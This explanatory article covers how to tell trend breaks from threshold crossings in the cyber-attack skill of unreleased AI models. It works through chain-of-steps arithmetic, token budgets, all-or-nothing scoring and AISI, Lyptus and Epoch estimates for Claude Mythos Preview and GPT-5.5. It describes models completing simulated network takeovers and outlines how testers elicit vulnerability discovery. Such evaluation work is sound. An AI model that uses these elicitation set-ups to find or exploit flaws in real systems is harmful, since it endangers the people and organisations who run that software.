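# Sudden jumps in the cybersecurity skill of unreleased AI models

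## What a jump in cyber capability means

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can find security weaknesses in software and write code that exploits them. Their skill at this has grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked it since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks, while the newest one could carry out attacks that would take a professional days. The American company Anthropic announced that model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and decided not to offer it to the general public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "a kind of accelerating exponential" and called the model "a particularly big jump along that point", as quoted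 in McGuinness's *A Preview of Claude Mythos*.

That spring, people used "jump" and similar words to mean two different things. Some meant the gap in performance between the new model and earlier ones. A draft Anthropic post that leaked before the launch referred to "a step change" in performance, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model, describes "a striking leap in scores". Others meant that attackers or defenders could now do something they couldn't before. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Anthony Grieco, chief security and trust officer at the network company Cisco, who said that AI capabilities "have crossed a threshold". Either description can be true of a model without the other, so the two meanings need separate names.

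A capability trend is a curve, usually exponential, fitted to the scores of the best models at each date. A trend break is a score that is further above the curve than the usual scatter explains. A threshold crossing is the first time a model can do something that matters for risk, whether or not its score is above the curve.

### A worked example

One common measure of AI models is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. To measure a model's time horizon, testers time skilled people on tasks of many lengths, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of success rate against task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate.

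Suppose that the 50% time horizon of the best models starts at one hour and doubles every four months. It then reaches two hours in month 4, four hours in month 8 and eight hours in month 12. Suppose also that taking over a small office network takes a skilled attacker six hours, and that the threshold is a six-hour horizon. The three imaginary models below are each compared with this curve separately.

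| Model | Month of release | Horizon on the trend | Horizon of the model | Months ahead of trend | Past six hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 0 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 4 | No |
| C | 8 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 4 | Yes |

Model A is exactly as good as the trend predicted, but it is the first model able to do the dangerous task. Model B is twice as good as predicted but still can't do the task. Model C is twice as good as predicted and can do it. Judged only by whether they can do the task, A and C are equally dangerous, but only C should make the forecaster doubt the trend.

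Whether B and C count as trend breaks depends on how far earlier models typically fell from the trend line. A four-month gap is large if most of them were within a month of the line, but ordinary if they were routinely five months to either side.

AISI's results on a simulated company network show the same distinction. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to complete all 32, doing so in three of ten attempts. That first complete attack is a crossing regardless of the averages. Whether the six-step increase in the average is also a trend break depends on how fast the average had been rising before, which cannot be determined from these two figures alone.

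### Measuring the distance from a trend

To build a capability trend, an analyst scores many models on the same test, orders them by date, and keeps only those that beat every earlier model, since the trend tracks the best available at each moment. The analyst then fits a straight line to the logarithms of these scores over time. The line represents exponential growth in the original scores, and its slope gives the doubling time, the number of months the score takes to double. The fit should exclude a new model that might break the trend, because including it would pull the line towards that model and shrink the gap between them.

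The gap can be stated as a ratio ("twice the expected score"), but ratios from different tests are hard to compare. Time is a more convenient unit. The months a model is ahead of trend are the months between its own date and the later date at which the curve reaches its score. If D is the doubling time in months, S the model's score and T the score on the trend at the same date, then

months ahead = D × log₂(S / T).

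Model B has D = 4 and S / T = 2, so it is four months ahead of the trend. A score 1.5 times the trend would put it about 2.3 months ahead. Some capability indexes rise linearly, and for those the lead is the model's distance above the trend line divided by the index's yearly gain. If an index gains 15 points a year, a model five points above the line is four months ahead.

If the estimated doubling time is wrong, this measure will be wrong too. A model with twice the expected score is four months ahead if scores double every four months, but seven months ahead if they double every seven. It is also easy to confuse months ahead of the trend with months of progress since the previous model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates the progress from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, partly from index scores read off a graph by eye. One method gives about six months of progress at the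 earlier rate, and another gives more than eight, all within two months. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend, subtracting those two months puts Mythos Preview roughly four to six and a half months ahead.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for lessons about AI, had earlier measured jumps in much the same way. It looked for inventions that departed sharply from the previous trend and expressed each jump as years of progress at the previous rate. One example is the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s. AI Impacts had no data series for the largest ships of every kind, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's ships of the line and found it about 400 years ahead in both displacement and cargo capacity. That figure assumes that ship size grows linearly or exponentially. The warships seem to have grown faster than that, along a curve that steepened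 towards the late 1860s, which would make the *Great Eastern*'s lead smaller.

Amodei's remark raises the same problem. If AI progress is an accelerating exponential, a plain exponential fitted to older models will be too low, so recent models will tend to land above it even if none of them is a leap. One model is not enough evidence to distinguish a leap from acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks Mythos Preview might be part of an acceleration, especially on tasks where a model works on its own for a long time, but he notes that it is a single data point. Its performance might also be explained by an unusually large increase in training computation, which Anthropic might not be able to repeat. In that case, capability would have jumped once without a change in its underlying growth rate.

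A trend break is also specific to the measure used. McGuinness reports that Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, against 53.4% for Opus 4.6. On OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, he reports 79.6% for Mythos Preview against 75% for GPT-5.4, a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The two gaps are only roughly comparable because the comparison models differ, but they are a reason to be careful with any claim that a model "jumped" that doesn't name the measure.

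### The skills and the tests

Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software. Security researchers call the weakness a zero-day if the software's makers do not know about it. Exploit development is the next stage, in which an attacker turns a weakness into a working means of unauthorised access or control.

Many weaknesses are never turned into working exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a flaw that the model found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates cloud customers on shared hardware. The flaw let one customer's machine write to memory it should not have had access to, but Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit from it. AI models can also develop the skills of finding and exploiting weaknesses at different times. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the model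 for Anthropic, report that Opus 4.6 was already good at finding weaknesses, but its success rate at developing exploits on its own was generally near zero.

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the model attacks a small target system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. AISI sorts its CTFs into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It notes that even the expert tasks test specific skills in isolation.

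A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", runs from the first survey of a corporate network to its full takeover. AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. A range is closer to a real break-in than a puzzle is, but AISI's ranges are still easier than a real break-in in some respects, because they have no active defenders and don't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm.

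These results all depend on how much computation the testers allow. A token is roughly one word of text, and a token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens on its easier CTFs, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on its ranges. Mythos Preview's performance on the ranges was still improving when it reached the limit, so its score there is a lower bound on what it can do. If testers give newer models more tokens than they gave older ones, part of the apparent progress comes from the larger budget.

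The budget is one part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, repeated attempts and computation. Elicitation can be simple. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container, gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability, and let it experiment. Before this, they had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain something interesting. They started separate copies on different files so that the copies would not all find the same bug, and used a final copy to filter out trivial reports. A weaker set-up might have missed much of what they found. If the set-up changes between tests of two models, its effect on the results can be mistaken for a difference between the models.

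A test is saturated when scores are so near the achievable maximum that it no longer separates models. Two models at 97% and 98% may be close in ability or very far apart. A saturated test can therefore hide a trend break, and its scores are no use for fitting a curve. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview mostly saturated the benchmarks they had used to follow earlier models, so they turned to undiscovered flaws in real software. This also ruled out memorised answers, since nobody had solved these problems before. However, the new results have no long series of older scores behind them, which makes it harder to measure a trend.

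### What "before release" covers

A developer can learn that a model has new cyber skills well before the public hears of the model. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which testers can examine while training continues. Later checkpoints may be more capable, so an early test can understate the finished model's skills.

The developer tests the model during or after training. Carlini and colleagues describe findings from about a month of work with Mythos Preview before its launch. Outsiders may also have access in this period. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected companies the model for defensive work, mentions that many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic told Platformer that it had also briefed senior US officials, including some at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security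 Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests new models. Bodies such as AISI get early access for testing, and their staff can run their own CTFs and ranges instead of relying on the developer's account.

An "unreleased" model can be one that a few employees have seen or one that dozens of companies use every day. Mythos Preview moved from the first kind towards the second at launch, when Anthropic gave access to over 40 organisations besides the named partners but had no plan to make it generally available.

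Tests in this period often run without safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from a model. Such tests measure what the model is able to do, which is usually more than an ordinary customer could get it to do after release.

The long gap between when a model first works and when it is released can also distort trend estimates. If an analyst dates Mythos Preview from the start of Anthropic's month of testing but dates older models from their launch, Mythos Preview will look about a month further ahead than it was. Analysts can avoid this by using the same kind of date for every model, though developers do not always publish those dates.

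Six models recur in the evidence:

- Claude Opus 4.6 is the Anthropic model of 5 February 2026, and the usual baseline for Mythos Preview.
- Claude Mythos Preview is the general-purpose Anthropic model of 7 April 2026.
- GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model from the generation before GPT-6.
- GPT-5.6 Sol is a later OpenAI model of that same generation.
- GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI brought out in September 2026, is the other main case of an apparent jump.
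- GPT-6.2 Astra is a successor to GPT-6 Astra in the same OpenAI line.

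## Why steady improvement can produce a sudden crossing

Model A in the worked example crossed a threshold while exactly on the trend. Real models can cross a threshold for several reasons, a few of which would also put them above the trend. These causes affect test results differently, so testers can sometimes tell which one was responsible.

### Long chains of steps

An attack on a network is a chain of steps, and any failure that the attacker can't repair ends it. Suppose that the attack has n steps and that a model passes each one with the same probability p, whatever happened at the steps before. It passes the first two with probability p × p, and all n with probability pⁿ. The average number of steps it completes before its first failure follows from the same assumption. The chance of completing at least k steps is pᵏ, and adding up these chances for every k from 1 to n gives

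average steps completed = p + p² + … + pⁿ = p(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p).

For an attack of 32 steps the formulas give:

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

A tester who measured only single steps would see the pass rate rise from 90% to 99%, and progress would seem nearly over, even though success on whole attacks had risen from 3% to 72%.

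*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s. That number is ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the share of individual steps the model passes. For a success rate of 50%, a model that passes 99% of steps can complete about 69 steps, compared with about 138 at 99.5% and about 693 at 99.9%. Task length can therefore keep growing exponentially while the gains in step accuracy get smaller.

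Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, made a similar argument with time in place of steps. He used data from METR, a non-profit that measures the time horizons of AI models, mostly on software tasks. If a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of work (counted in the time a person would need), its success rate falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the task length squares the success rate, so when a new model doubles the half-life, its success rate on a given task is the square root of the old model's.

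If an attack needs 20 hours of skilled work, and the models' half-life starts at 2.5 hours and doubles every four months, the success rate rises from 0.4% to 6%, then to 25%, 50% and 71%. Although the half-life doubles steadily, a tester who made ten attempts with each new model would probably see no success at first, perhaps one in month 4, two or three in month 8 and about five in month 12.

### The chain model and AISI's network range

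Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps on AISI's 32-step range and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22, which allows a rough test of this. From these averages, the formula gives pass rates of about 95.3% and 97.6% per step. The failure rate per step therefore roughly halves, from 4.7% to 2.4%, and the predicted chance of finishing the whole attack rises from about 22% to 46%. The actual completion rates were lower, with Opus 4.6 finishing none of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview finishing three of ten.

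Both models did worse than predicted, but each made only ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 22% would fail all ten about 9% of the time, and one with a true rate of 46% would succeed three times or fewer about 24% of the time. The number of finished attacks alone therefore does not rule out the simple chain.

The failed attempts fit the formula less well. If Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps three times and averaged 22 over ten attempts, its seven failures averaged about 18 steps, where the formula predicts about 13. The failures of Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, against a prediction of about 12. In their failed attempts, both models got further on average than they would if all steps were equally hard, as one would expect if some of the hardest steps come late.

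A chain of steps is harder to finish when some steps are harder than others, even if the average pass rate is the same. With an average of 97.6%, a model would finish 46% of its attacks if all 32 steps were equally hard. If 31 steps were certain and one contained all the difficulty, the model would pass that step, and therefore finish the attack, only 23% of the time.

Failures that cluster in certain attempts instead raise the share of attacks the model finishes. Suppose that half of all attempts start well and then cannot fail, while the other half pass each step 95.2% of the time. The average pass rate per step is still 97.6%, but the model now finishes about 60% of its attacks.

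The calculation also leaves out a model's ability to fix its own mistakes. A model that fails 5% of steps and repairs half of those failures does as well as one that fails 2.5% and repairs none. So a model no more accurate than Opus 4.6 at the first try could match Mythos Preview on this range by noticing and fixing half of its mistakes. There is some evidence that models have become better at this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers compared samples of failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and a later one, and found the later one much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

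Step-by-step pass rates for both models would settle much of this. The chain is the right explanation if most of the 32 rates rose a little, but not if nearly all of the change is in one or two steps. In either case, the chain explains only how a halved failure rate leads to a first complete attack, not why the failure rate halved between two models released two months apart.

### Whether failures get more or less likely during a task

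The assumption of a constant failure rate affects how sudden a crossing will be, and researchers disagree about it. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn almost always right. But within 15 turns, even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

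Accuracy fell as the run went on, partly because the text grew longer. To look for another cause, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, and found that the more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models had the same weakness, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not. GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, managed 432. A change in training method seems to have removed one source of failure all at once, which could produce a real jump. The task is artificial, though, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports failure rates that rise during a run, with performance collapsing in as few as sixteen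 self-directed steps.

METR's data seemed to show the opposite. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his constant-rate model after Gus Hamilton fitted the data with a curve that has one more parameter, k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, rises during a task if k is higher and falls if k is lower. Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. A falling rate would also explain why the horizons at 80% success in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* are four to six times shorter than those at 50%. With a constant rate, they would be only about three times shorter.

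But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate seem to fall even if it is constant within every task. Models fail the hard tasks early, so the long tasks they complete are disproportionately easy. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves of the usual shape can come from constant or even rising failure rates within tasks, however precisely the curves are measured.

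Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether a model's failure rate changes as the work goes on. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a two-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a four-hour task of the same kind. If the rate rises, the single four-hour task is harder. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no clear indication of a falling rate for any model. The comparison indicated a rising rate for all five leading models in the older release of the data. The result was weaker in the newer release and disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people. The preprint has a single author, who acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, and it relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. It is still a good reason not to treat the falling rate as established.

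The value of k affects how quickly an attack goes from rarely succeeding to succeeding often. Suppose that time horizons double every four months, that k stays the same from model to model, and that the success rate on some attack is now 5%. With a constant failure rate (k = 1), the success rate reaches 50% in a little over eight months. With k = 0.6 it takes about fourteen months, and with k = 1.5 less than six. If failures are concentrated late in an attack, defenders will have less time between the first rare successes and routine ones.

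### All-or-nothing scores

How testers score an attempt can make steady progress look abrupt. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller language models and appeared in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the abruptness came largely from the choice of score. If an answer counts only when every character is right, models that get steadily more characters right will score close to zero for a long time and then climb quickly. The same models improve smoothly on a score that gives partial credit.

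Getting every character of an answer right is like completing every step of an attack chain, and AISI's range shows the same effect in a single set of runs. Mythos Preview completed 38% more steps than Opus 4.6, which was enough for it to finish at least one full attack when Opus 4.6 had finished none.

All-or-nothing scores are also noisy. A model that fails ten times out of ten may still have a true success rate of up to about 26%. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview had been equally able, Mythos Preview would still have had all three successes about one time in ten by chance. The first complete attack did happen, but three successes are weak evidence of how much the ability had grown. The evidence became stronger when AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished six times in ten. If the models were equally able, a split of six to none would happen by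 chance less than one time in a hundred.

A critic of Schaeffer and colleagues could answer that attackers also either succeed or fail. An intruder who is stopped at step 31 has not taken over the network, and an incomplete exploit is no use to someone who needs a working one. All-or-nothing scoring may therefore be the right way to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, with partial-credit scoring useful mainly as a warning that the crossing is near.

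That answer is only partly right. An intruder who gets halfway may already have stolen passwords or documents, and a skilled person can take over where the model gets stuck. Attackers can also retry. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, so an attacker with many targets may find it useful long before a tester sees it succeed regularly. For some attackers, the crossing will therefore come earlier than a test with a single pass mark shows.

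### A last missing skill

A model can be far worse at one step of an attack than at the others. Suppose it passes each of 31 steps 99% of the time and the remaining one only 2% of the time. It finishes between 1% and 2% of its attacks. If the weak step improves to 50% and nothing else changes, it finishes 37%. The model already had the skills for the other steps, but testers could not see them.

AISI may have seen this on its second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so its failure to complete the range is little evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the newer checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts. Either gaining a missing skill or improving slightly at every step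 would explain the change.

Better evidence comes from much smaller models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of the Pythia model, each trained ten times from different random starting points, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. For much of training, a model gave the right answer a very low probability. Then the probability rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump differed from run to run, although larger models tended to jump earlier.

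The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it uses at each point. When Baherwani and colleagues put the patterns from just after the jump into the checkpoint from just before it, they recovered most of the missing performance. The rest of the earlier model was evidently good enough already, and it mainly lacked the later attention patterns, which were spread over several parts of the network.

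Randomness in training could also make such jumps unpredictable. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting point and the order of the data. They then tested the models on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes the results fell into two groups: runs that had learned a method that worked on longer sums, and runs that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models got bigger, but a series with one model of each size could jump from one group to the other.

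The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error. This is evidence against the view that better scoring would remove every jump, and against the idea that each ability appears at a fixed model size.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset the top layer of a small commercial model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near zero because they had not relearned how to answer in the required format. Others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Answering in the right format is a trivial skill, but a model that lacks it cannot score, however much it knows.

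If frontier models behave the same way, a developer that trains one large model could gain or miss a skill by luck, and the resulting jump would be real. Nobody has shown this for cyber skills, and testing it by repeating a frontier training run dozens of times would be far too expensive. The larger models in both studies succeeded in most or all of their runs, which suggests that luck matters mainly for skills at the edge of what a model of that size can learn. An attack also draws on many skills, and if models gain these at different times, their overall ability to carry out attacks may still rise smoothly.

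Testers can look for a missing skill in an older model without retraining it. They can complete the hard step for the model, or start it just after that step, and see whether it finishes the attack. If it does, it already had the skills for the remaining steps. If it soon fails at another step, its weakness was more general.

### Gaps between tests

Outsiders learn about a model's abilities only when somebody tests it. In the example of the 20-hour attack, someone who tested in month 4 and again in month 12 would see success go from 6% to 50%, without seeing the gradual rise in between. Longer gaps between tests make the apparent jump bigger.

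An unusually large training run can have a similar effect, because the developer makes as much progress in one model as others would have spread over several. The next model after a long gap can still be on the trend curve, which kept rising in the meantime, but a model from an unusually large run will be above the curve for its date. Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6, so a long gap can't explain its lead. Todd raised the possibility of a large run, which could explain it.

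Testers can miss progress within a single model too. Two versions of Mythos Preview gave such different results that AISI remarks that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases". Testing many checkpoints from one training run would show whether the ability improved gradually or appeared between two neighbouring checkpoints, as it did in the small models studied by Baherwani and colleagues. AISI tested two checkpoints, and only the developer has them all.

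### Longer runs and larger token budgets

Raising the limit on computation in a test can by itself make a model seem to cross a threshold. According to AISI, no model could complete the 32-step range with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million would therefore have reported that every model failed, including Mythos Preview. If that tester then raised the limit to 100 million just as a new model arrived, the new model would seem to have crossed the threshold on its own. Shorter tasks have the same problem to a lesser degree. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million.

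Larger budgets also help newer models more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten models on 71 of AISI's hacking puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at that limit. The newer ones solved more of the puzzles at least twice in five attempts, and solved them more consistently, with both gains largest on the hardest puzzles. They also needed fewer tokens for the puzzles they could solve, so a fixed budget can itself produce a jump. Under a limit of 50 million tokens, a puzzle that takes 60 million is impossible until a more efficient model can solve it in 45 million.

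Splitting the budget into many short attempts isn't always a substitute for one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting helped least on software and mathematics tasks where the model works in a persistent environment and builds on its earlier work. A network attack also requires this. A long run may also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so in their main software and mathematics tests, the researchers let the models replace older text with a summary and continue.

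This is the easiest explanation to check, because testers can rerun older models with the new budget. AISI has in effect done so for the main comparison on the 32-step range, since Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had the same token limit. The newer model's advantage may still depend on the size of that limit, and nobody knows how Opus 4.6 would perform with several times as many tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a wide range of budgets and comparing generations of models at the same budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, concludes that testing the cyber skills of recent models requires large budgets.

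### Spillover from general skills

In Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues write that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have its cybersecurity skills, and that these followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities.

Spillover from general skills can be sudden because an attack needs several of them at once, so their success rates multiply. Suppose an attack requires a model to understand unfamiliar code, work out how a flaw could be used, and keep going for hours without losing track. If the model succeeds at each of these half the time, it completes one attack in eight. If all three rates rise to 80%, it completes about half. A forecaster who followed only cyber scores would have little warning of the rise, though general tests of coding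 and reasoning might have given some.

Outsiders can check parts of this account, such as whether general and cyber scores rise together, and the evidence so far is that they do. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, and METR's data on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step range in three of ten attempts, so at least one other developer reached a similar level soon afterwards. These results are consistent with spillover, but they would look much the same if both companies had trained their models on hacking.

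Outsiders can't check the training itself. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents, for reports that Anthropic was keeping secret until the software's makers had fixed the flaws. Once a report is released, anyone can check that it matches its hash, which confirms that Anthropic already had the report in April. The hashes make the claims about bugs checkable, but they don't show what the model learned from. The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out indirect learning. Ordinary collections of code contain many security patches, bug reports and published exploits, and a model can learn from these without any training that its developer would describe as training in hacking.

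The spillover claim could be tested directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with security material and one without, and comparing their cyber skills. Anthropic could do this on a small scale, or let an independent auditor examine its training data and exercises. The claim is plausible and comes from the people best placed to know, but until one of these checks is done, it rests on a developer's description of its own product.

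## How far recent models stood above the trend

Several groups have estimated how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, some in cyber skills and others in general capability. Their estimates range from almost nothing to more than half a year.

### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI tests models on what it calls a narrow suite of cyber tasks. Each task gives the model a self-contained target and tests a skill such as web exploitation or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It runs each model on the suite with a simple set of tools and at most 2.5 million tokens per task, then calculates the model's 80% time horizon from its success rates. Finally, it fits an exponential trend to the best models' horizons.

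AISI keeps the token limit low because it can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks, and without the limit the latest models almost never fail. Using the same limit for every model also keeps the results comparable over time. However, the limit makes the horizons understate what models can do, especially newer ones, which gain the most from extra tokens.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published that figure a month later in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI had lowered its estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. To check that this estimate didn't depend on any single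 model, AISI repeated the fit with each model left out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026 and landed far above both curves. AISI has published one example of a horizon, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If horizons had doubled every eight months from that level, the best model's would have reached about 28 minutes when Mythos Preview came out a little over six months later. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would have reached about 40 minutes, and the extremes of the leave-one-out range give 38 and 46. Under the same token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the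 limit.

Those six successes are too small a sample to establish a horizon of eight hours. A model able to solve only 60% of all tasks of that length would still solve all six tasks in a random sample about one time in twenty. Its 80% horizon would be well below eight hours, since 80% horizons in METR's software data are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The table below applies the formula for months ahead to a few hypothetical horizons. It uses expected values of 40 minutes on the faster trend and 28 minutes on the slower one.

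| If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was | Months ahead of the 4.7-month trend | Months ahead of the 8-month trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 | 9 |
| 2 hours | 7 | 17 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 25 |
| 8 hours | 17 | 33 |

The choice of trend affects the lead about as much as the horizon does. A forecaster still using the November estimate in April would have calculated a lead roughly two or more times as long as one based on the February estimate.

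AISI calculates its error bars by redrawing the tasks and runs at random 1,000 times and recalculating the horizon each time. The bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend far upwards because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and neither model failed often enough on the long tasks to show where its success rate starts to drop. In May, AISI said it could not tell whether the two models' jumps were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. In July, it counted them among the largest jumps it had observed since it began testing.

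### Two independent studies of cyber horizons

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, separately measured cyber horizons with METR's method, using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, the best models in the study, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert about three hours.

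Lyptus has no result for Mythos Preview, but its data are useful for judging the baseline. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, which summarises a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, places those two models above both fitted curves. Cyber horizons may therefore have been rising faster than the older trend by February, two months before Mythos Preview. If so, some of Mythos Preview's lead over a curve fitted to older models comes from an acceleration that had already begun.

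In the study, the testers raised the horizon to about 10.5 hours by increasing the token budget from two million to ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress.

An earlier study found a similar growth rate but much shorter horizons. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks, with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long. Horizons were doubling about every five months, but the best models of mid-2025 completed six-minute tasks only half the time. If that trend had continued to February 2026, the horizon would have been less than 20 minutes, about a tenth of what Lyptus measured. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), Peters lists the single-shot runs and the human time estimates among the study's limitations.

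A horizon from one suite should not be compared with a trend from another. The doubling times agree much better than the horizons do, at about 5 months for Peters, 5.7 for Lyptus since 2024, and 4.7 for AISI since late 2024.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Combining many tests, including harder ones, can get around the ceiling of a single suite. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, did this in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index and compared new models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

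A plain average of the scores would be misleading, because different models have taken different tests, and a model that took only hard ones would look weak. The index uses item response theory instead, a method from educational testing that puts the models and the tests on one scale. Each model has a capability C. Each test has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply the test separates models close to its difficulty. The expected score is

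score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. The analyst's software looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models that took several tests link those tests, so no model has to take every test.

To see what saturation does to such an index, take an easy test with a difficulty of 140 and a hard one with a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.2:

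| Capability of the model | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 155 | 95% | 27% |
| 165 | 99% | 73% |

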